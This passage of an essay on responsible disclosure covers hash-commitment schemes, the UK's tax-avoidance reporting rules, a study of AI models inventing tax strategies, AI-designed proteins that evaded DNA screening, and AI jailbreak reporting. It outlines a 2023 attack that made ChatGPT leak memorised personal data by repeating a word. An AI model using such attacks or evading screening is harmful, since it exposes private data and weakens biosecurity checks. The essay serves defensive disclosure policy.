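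Tiered access gives the full details to a few vetted people and a summary to everyone else. Some biologists favour a similar arrangement for dangerous data. The sealed report in Georgia shows that restricting access can leave out the people who can make the repair. The court did not tell the parties to share the report with Dominion until five months after the researchers had filed it. Whoever draws up the tiers should start with the people who can fix the weakness.

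The last method is to publish only a cryptographic fingerprint, as Anthropic does for the flaws its models find. The finder writes her report, m, and joins it to a long random string, r. She then computes

h = H(r + m)

where the plus sign means "followed by" and H is a hash function, the calculation that produces the fingerprint. She publishes h. Nobody can work backwards from it to the report, and she cannot later produce a different report with the same fingerprint. When she eventually releases r and m, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that she had written the report by the date she posted h.

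The random string matters more for an institutional weakness than for a software one, because the report may be a single sentence that an attacker could guess. He could have an AI model write a million plausible sentences, then compute their fingerprints in about a second and look for a match. If the random string r is 128 bits long, he would also have to guess which of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ strings the finder had used.

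A fingerprint doesn't show that the owner received the report, so the finder should also ask for a signed receipt. Nor does it show good intentions. Proof that the Transition Integrity Project had thought of everything in advance would hardly have reassured the people who attacked it. A dishonest finder could also post fingerprints of a hundred contradictory warnings and later reveal only the one that came true, unless a public register records how many fingerprints each person has filed.

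### When one sentence gives it away

Halderman and Springall could withhold a few technical details because an attacker who knew roughly what was wrong would still have had to build the attack. The scholar with two emergency provisions has no such details to withhold, because once she has written that the second provision cancels the check in the first, a president's lawyers can use the weakness without further help.

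Partial descriptions are therefore risky for her. Before publishing one, she could give it to an AI model, along with the country's laws, and ask which gap it refers to. If the model finds the gap within a few tries, other readers can too. She would have to run the model on her own machine, or the company that operates it might see what she was looking for. Even if the model doesn't find the gap, next year's better models might.

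A fingerprint is safe to publish however short the idea is, but it puts no pressure on anyone because nobody can tell whether the text behind it describes a serious weakness. The finder could add pressure by letting one trusted auditor read the report. The auditor could then announce only that a serious weakness exists somewhere in the country's laws, that the legislature received a report of it on a certain date, and that nothing has happened since.

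The finder could also campaign for a reform that covers much more than the weakness she found. A bill like the ARTICLE ONE Act, which would make emergencies expire automatically, might limit the damage from her two provisions along with dozens of others, and a reader could not tell which of them had prompted it. But a broad bill would draw more opposition than a narrow one.

Secrecy is little use when the person most likely to exploit a weakness already knows about it. This is true of the weakness in the National Emergencies Act, so the finder may as well publish everything, including how people could recognise an abuse and whom they should refuse to obey. If the weakness is hidden and exploiting it depends on surprise, she should probably withhold the details even after her deadline has passed. She can still set a deadline, but she should promise the auditor's announcement on that day rather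 than the details.

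## Has disclosure worked outside software?

Nobody appears to have run a disclosure programme for constitutions, but people in a few other fields have tried something similar. Tax law is the most useful comparison, because its weaknesses are gaps in legal text that a legislature has to close. Britain has required people to report some of these gaps since 2004.

### Britain's duty to report tax schemes

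HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, understands tax avoidance as using tax law to gain an advantage "that Parliament never intended", according to *Tax avoidance* (2012), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament. This is very close to Schneier's definition of a hack. Avoidance is legal, so the firms that designed avoidance schemes had no reason to tell HMRC about them. HMRC usually learned of a scheme from tax returns, which arrived months after the end of the year in which people had used it.

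In 2004 Parliament created the Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes regime (DOTAS) to give HMRC an earlier warning. It works as follows:

1. The promoter, meaning the firm that designs or sells a scheme, has to explain to HMRC how it works within five days of first marketing it.
2. HMRC gives the scheme a reference number, and the promoter passes the number on to its clients.
3. Clients write the number on their tax returns. Since 2011 promoters have also had to tell HMRC who these clients are.
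4. HMRC decides whether to accept that the scheme works, challenge it in court or advise ministers to change the law.

If the promoter is abroad, or a company invented the scheme for its own use, the user has to report it instead. Reporting a scheme does not affect whether it is lawful.

The UK's Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes (DOTAS) rules require promoters to report the loopholes they sell, which in effect makes attackers hand over their own exploits. Promoters are unusual finders because they make their living from what they report, whereas Google had no use for the curl flaw that its Big Sleep agent found.

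The rules also use a list of "hallmarks" to exclude ordinary tax planning, which would otherwise generate more reports than HMRC could handle. One hallmark is that a promoter would want to keep the scheme secret from HMRC, and another is that the promoter could charge a premium fee for it. *The Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes Regime* (Devereux, Freedman and Vella, 2012), an academic review commissioned by the National Audit Office, describes the problems with an overly broad regime. New York State's tax department, for example, received more than 28,000 disclosure statements for 2005 and 2006. The review adds that some promoters might report too much on purpose, to hide the schemes that matter. An institution that invited reports of its weaknesses could face the same tactic, and AI would make it easy to produce the excess reports.

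### What DOTAS achieved by 2012

Promoters had disclosed 2,289 schemes by the end of March 2012. Over the same period the government made 93 changes to tax law to reduce avoidance, although the National Audit Office cautions that some might have happened without DOTAS. Devereux and colleagues cite a lower official count of 60 measures that drew on the reports.

The fastest fix the auditors describe took eight days. On 5 March 2012 a promoter disclosed a scheme that used a property business to create artificial losses, which wealthy people could set against their other income. HMRC thought tens of millions of pounds were already at risk. On 13 March a minister announced a change in the law, which Parliament later passed with effect from that day.

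This backdating avoids the main danger of publishing a flaw, because by the time readers of the minister's statement learned that the loophole existed, it was too late to use it. Software vendors can't do this, since a patch protects only the machines that have installed it, whereas Parliament can change the tax treatment of everyone's transactions at once, starting from a past date.

HMRC can also act without settling whether a scheme works. Devereux and colleagues mention a 2011 case in which the government did not accept that a disclosed scheme had the effect its promoter claimed, but changed the rules anyway to remove any doubt. Similarly, a legislature that received a report about its emergency laws could clarify the wording, if doing so would do no harm, without waiting for a court to confirm the gap.

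Other schemes lasted much longer. In July 2007 a promoter disclosed one that paid employees through a trust, and in 2012 HMRC was still expecting to take its challenge to a tribunal the following year. Promoters also kept producing new schemes. They disclosed more than 100 in each of the four years to March 2012, many of them variations that worked around the latest change in the law. When the government acted against schemes based on partnership losses in March 2007, promoters moved to schemes based on interest payments. Tricks also came back in a different form after SocioHack's AI-written patches. HMRC responded to the variations by drafting some of its changes around a broad principle, so that one change would block many related schemes.

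It is hard to say how much money all this saved, partly because tax rates, court rulings and public attitudes to avoidance were changing at the same time. HMRC estimated in 2009 that DOTAS brought in an extra £225 million to £650 million a year. A minister later claimed that it had closed off £12.5 billion in avoidance opportunities, but Devereux and colleagues could not work out what that figure represented.

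Still, the regime clearly got some loopholes closed faster, probably for three reasons. First, the government wanted them closed because it was losing money to avoidance, about £5 billion in 2010–11 by HMRC's estimate. Second, income tax lapses unless Parliament renews it each year, so there is a regular finance act that a government with a majority can use to close loopholes. Third, reporting was compulsory, and most promoters complied, including large accountancy firms that had reputations to protect.

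### Promoters stop reporting

The duty to report was hard to enforce against anyone determined to resist it. From September 2007 HMRC opened 365 enquiries into suspected failures to report, and in most of them it concluded that the promoter had done nothing wrong. By 2012 it had obtained only 11 penalties against promoters, each of £5,000, although it thought schemes used by individuals and smaller companies had put £10.2 billion at risk. A promoter could usually escape a penalty by producing a lawyer's opinion that the scheme did not need reporting, which counted as a "reasonable excuse".

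Figures in HMRC's *Section 7* (2020) show what happened next.

| Tax year | Schemes given a reference number |
|---|---|
| 2005–06 | 607 |
| 2008–09 | 130 |
| 2011–12 | 129 |
| 2013–14 | 38 |
| 2014–15 | 9 |
| 2018–19 | 16 |

The fall in reports to single figures coincided with a new HMRC power, introduced in 2014, to demand disputed tax up front from people who use certain schemes. One of the three conditions for using it is that the scheme falls under DOTAS, so a promoter that reported a scheme exposed its clients to an early bill. HMRC believes this is why reports fell, since about as many people were using schemes after 2014 as before. Of roughly 250 schemes that disguised pay as loans, promoters had reported only about 113, and none of those reports came after March 2014.

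By 2022 HMRC believed that 20 to 30 promoters were behind most of the schemes on the market, according to ICAEW's *HMRC releases tax avoidance scheme summary*. In *Criminalising tax avoidance*, the tax lawyer Dan Neidle (2025) describes a complete breakdown in reporting among these promoters. He writes that his team had investigated many schemes, all of which should have been disclosed and none of which had been. Penalties had not helped. A tribunal approved a £1 million penalty against the promoter of one scheme, Hyrax, but HMRC never recovered any of it.

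Neidle's team presumably looks for the worst schemes, so its sample is weak evidence about ordinary tax advisers. He also thinks the schemes have changed. Fifteen years ago many relied on real loopholes, while almost all of today's are "hopeless" and would fail in court, so their promoters can stay in business only by hiding them. If he is right, DOTAS helped to close many of the real gaps but then failed against people who sell worthless schemes. HMRC's estimates fit this reading. Its *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK (2020 to 2021)* puts the tax lost to avoidance that year at about £1.2 billion, far below the £5 billion of a decade earlier, though the two figures may not be strictly comparable.

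The government has since tried to restore the threat of punishment. HMRC used to need a tribunal's approval for each penalty, but since 18 March 2026 it has been able to impose them directly, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Tax Authority Issues Guidance on Avoidance Scheme Penalties* (2026). HMRC's *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance schemes* (2025) also proposed a ban on promoting schemes that have no realistic prospect of success. An earlier HMRC draft would have made it a crime not to report a scheme. Neidle had suggested that offence, but changed his mind after prosecutors and defence lawyers told him how hard it would be to explain a DOTAS case to a jury. It is too early to tell whether direct penalties will bring the reports back.

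The power HMRC gained in 2014 made sense as a way to collect tax, but it gave promoters a strong reason not to disclose, and HMRC lost most of its early warnings. A channel for reporting institutional weaknesses could fail in the same way.

### Tax strategies written by AI

DOTAS is designed for tax schemes that people invent. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025), Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme tested whether AI models could also invent such schemes, and had to decide what to publish.

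They built a collection of 36 known American tax strategies, most of them from a public list of abusive transactions kept by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS practises partial disclosure itself, describing each strategy clearly enough to warn people off but leaving out the details needed to copy it. A tax expert needed at least nine hours to reconstruct and check the steps of each one.

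The models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest:

- The best model could supply a missing step correctly a little over half the time.
- The researchers spoiled each strategy by changing one step so that it could not work. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 still judged 20 of the 36 potentially viable, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 14 and OpenAI's o3 12.
- Given only the relevant law, some background facts and a goal, OpenAI's o1-preview wrote a fully working strategy in 11 of 36 attempts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 7.

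Checking the results was expensive because an expert had to research the law behind each new strategy, and American tax lawyers often charge more than $1,000 an hour. AI graders were a poor substitute. The best had a rank correlation of only 0.48 with the expert's grades, where 1 would mean they ranked the strategies in the same order.

One of o1-preview's working strategies appeared to be new. The researchers searched court decisions and IRS documents for anything like it and found nothing.

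The team gave all 36 known strategies to researchers at the IRS and published five. It withheld the other 31, partly to keep future models from training on them and partly to keep them from people who want to use AI to reduce tax bills. Other researchers can see those 31 if they are working against tax abuse and sign an agreement. But the team published the apparently new strategy in full, with the prompt that produced it and a legal analysis of why it differs from earlier ones.

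This is the opposite of what coordinated disclosure calls for. The IRS already knew about the old strategies, while the new one was the closest thing in the project to a zero-day. The researchers do not say whether the IRS learned of it before the public did or had time to respond.

There is a case for publishing the tax strategy. Other experts needed to read it to check that it was new, and publication makes it easier for the IRS to recognise on a tax return. A single tax strategy is also unlikely to do irreversible harm. Publishing a gap in a country's emergency laws would be much harder to defend. In that case, researchers could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of their finding, send the details to someone able to close the gap, and wait before making them public.

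Tax law still meets most of the five conditions. The owner can fix a loophole and wants to, the fix can be quick, and a backdated announcement helps the government more than it helps avoiders. Checking is the weak point because courts can take years to decide whether a scheme works, but HMRC can often avoid the dispute by changing the law.

### A confidential repair in biosecurity

Scientists order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, who run each order through software that looks for sequences linked to toxins and dangerous germs. In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft found that AI tools for designing proteins could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that this software missed. They worked only on computers, so they did not establish that the altered proteins would be harmful.

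The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that nearly all the redesigned sequences passed the suppliers' screening. Horvitz took a paper on the problem to a workshop in October 2023, where the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council told him he probably shouldn't distribute it.

The team then had to decide whom to tell. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, Jacob Beal, a scientist at the screening-software maker RTX BBN Technologies, helped them decide. They would include anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours, because such a person was already close to the secret. Horvitz also consulted Microsoft's security staff, and the team adopted a procedure modelled on the computer emergency response teams that coordinate responses to software flaws.

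The researchers worked in confidence for ten months with DNA suppliers, makers of screening software and biosecurity organizations to develop tests and patches. Microsoft says they published only after companies had widely adopted the patches. Wittmann and colleagues' paper appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025, about two years after the discovery.

The patches seem to have worked well. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* reports that every dangerous protein tested had AI-generated variants that got past at least one screening system, and that the patched software flagged 97% of such variants. According to the summary in *The Paraphrase Project* on Eric Horvitz's website, the improvement was for variants more likely to keep the original protein's function, which matter most. The remaining 3% could still get through, and a patch protects only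 orders screened by updated software.

Other scientists could not check the work without data that might also help someone repeat it to cause harm. The team asked government agencies and biosecurity groups for advice on publication. Some wanted everything published so that scientists could reproduce the work and build on it, while others wanted restraint.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the compromise. The paper is public, but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, holds the sensitive data and code, which the team sorted into tiers by how dangerous they might be. Researchers who want access must give their name, employer and purpose. A committee of experts reviews each request, and those it approves sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. Microsoft believes *Science* is the first leading journal to formally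 endorse such a system.

Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system indefinitely. The rules allow material to be released once it stops being dangerous, and they allow another trusted organization to take over if IBBIS closes. Reports of institutional weaknesses would need similar protection, because the officials who hold them can be dismissed, as the inspectors general were. A privately endowed custodian would be harder for a president to take control of, though it could not fix the weaknesses itself.

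This case meets the five conditions better than tax law does. Anyone with the screening software can check a report by running the sequence through it. A small group of companies could make the fix, and they had good reason to, since no honest supplier profits from selling DNA for a toxin. By the time the paper came out, defenders had the patches, and access to the data most useful to attackers was restricted.

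The remaining condition is harder to judge. The findings stayed secret for about two years, a very long embargo by software standards, and the AI tools that Horvitz and Wittmann used were open to everyone. There is no public evidence that anyone else found and used the flaw, but an attacker would be unlikely to announce it. The team may have been lucky that few people were looking. In 2026, with much better AI models available to more people, two years of secrecy would be riskier.

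### Reporting flaws in AI systems

AI companies are both software vendors and powerful institutions, so their handling of reports is a useful intermediate case. CVD suits ordinary security bugs in their products well, but it is less suited to harmful model behaviour, such as responses produced by a "jailbreak" (a way of wording requests that gets the model to ignore its safety training).

A case from 2023 shows that the software approach works only partly for AI models. Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities discovered that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever could make it print passages memorised in training, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI at the end of August, waited 90 days and published in November. ChatGPT soon began to refuse such requests, which mitigated the weakness but did not repair it. As the researchers had pointed out, blocking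 one request leaves the memorised text inside the model, where another request might extract it.

In March 2025, Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and many colleagues from machine learning, law and software security argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that reporting of AI flaws was far behind reporting of software flaws. They made three proposals. People who find flaws should follow agreed rules while testing and report on a standard form that gives a company enough detail to reproduce the problem. Companies should accept reports about a wide range of flaws, well beyond security bugs, and promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. Finally, somebody should build a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others.

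The third proposal addresses a problem with disclosing a flaw to only one company. If the finder then publishes, readers can try the same trick on the models of all the company's competitors. The DNS flaw of 2008 posed a similar problem, and rival vendors had to release their patches at the same time.

Developers have adopted parts of this. Anthropic has offered up to $25,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, one that defeats its safeguards across many dangerous questions, and OpenAI offered the same amount in July 2025 for one that defeated ChatGPT agent's biological safeguards. OpenAI chose the participants and had them sign non-disclosure agreements. The agreements keep dangerous jailbreaks out of public view, but they also remove the threat of publication, which pushes slow vendors to act. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google,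 Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats among themselves. This is a step towards the third proposal, but it covers only the member companies and gives outside finders no role. No coordinator appears to do everything for harmful model behaviour that CERT/CC does for software.

AI systems meet some of the conditions better than others. A model may give different answers to the same request, so a company may fail to reproduce a true report, and people disagree about which behaviour counts as a flaw. A company can change a model that runs on its own servers within hours, but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Companies usually want to fix flaws that embarrass them, but have less reason to fix behaviour that users like. Publication alerts other developers to a flaw, but also informs anyone who wants to attack their models before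 they respond.

### What a constitution lacks

| Condition | UK tax law | DNA screening | AI systems | Constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others can check the report | Partly, since courts can take years | Yes, by running the software | Partly, since outputs vary | Partly, since courts may not rule in advance |
| The owner can fix it | Yes, with a majority in Parliament | Yes, with a few companies cooperating | Yes, except for downloaded copies | Seldom without many other people's consent |
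| The fix beats rediscovery | Sometimes, though promoters have a head start | Apparently | Often for a filter, less often for the cause | Rarely, unless a mitigation counts |
| The owner is willing or pressed | Yes, because it loses revenue | Yes | Usually | Doubtful if the owner benefits |
| Publication helps defenders more | Yes, when the fix is backdated | Yes, after the patches and with some data withheld | Mixed | Depends on the weakness |

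In the first three columns, the person who can fix the weakness is rarely the one who wants to exploit it. The Treasury can close loopholes that taxpayers use, and a DNA supplier can fix screening that would let a customer order toxins. But a president who benefits from a gap in emergency law may also be able to veto a bill that would close it.

These owners can also see their losses. HMRC can estimate how much a loophole costs each year, and a minister can weigh that against the trouble of closing it. A constitutional gap does no damage until somebody uses it, so legislators have no regular losses to remind them that it is still there. If they leave it open, the damage may also be impossible to reverse, because someone who has seized power can dismiss the people who would have made the repair. HMRC, by contrast, can close a loophole after losing money to it and still pursue the people who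 used it.

The annual finance act may be the easiest of these advantages to copy, at least for some weaknesses. Countries do not vote every year on constitutional repairs, but the US Congress has passed a defence authorization act every year for more than six decades, and members could use it to repair gaps in the rules on military command. A president would also find it harder to block this act than a separate reform, because the armed forces depend on the act. In January 2021 Congress overrode Trump's veto of that year's act, the only veto it overrode in his first term.

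A legislature could also borrow compulsory reporting by requiring government lawyers to tell a committee, within days, whenever they advise that an existing law gives the executive a power nobody has used before. As with DOTAS, the duty would fall on the people who design the exploit, so an outsider would not have to discover it first. The requirement would probably catch officials who stretch a power for convenience, much as DOTAS caught the large accountancy firms. Anyone planning to seize power would ignore it, and might use an AI model instead of the lawyers.
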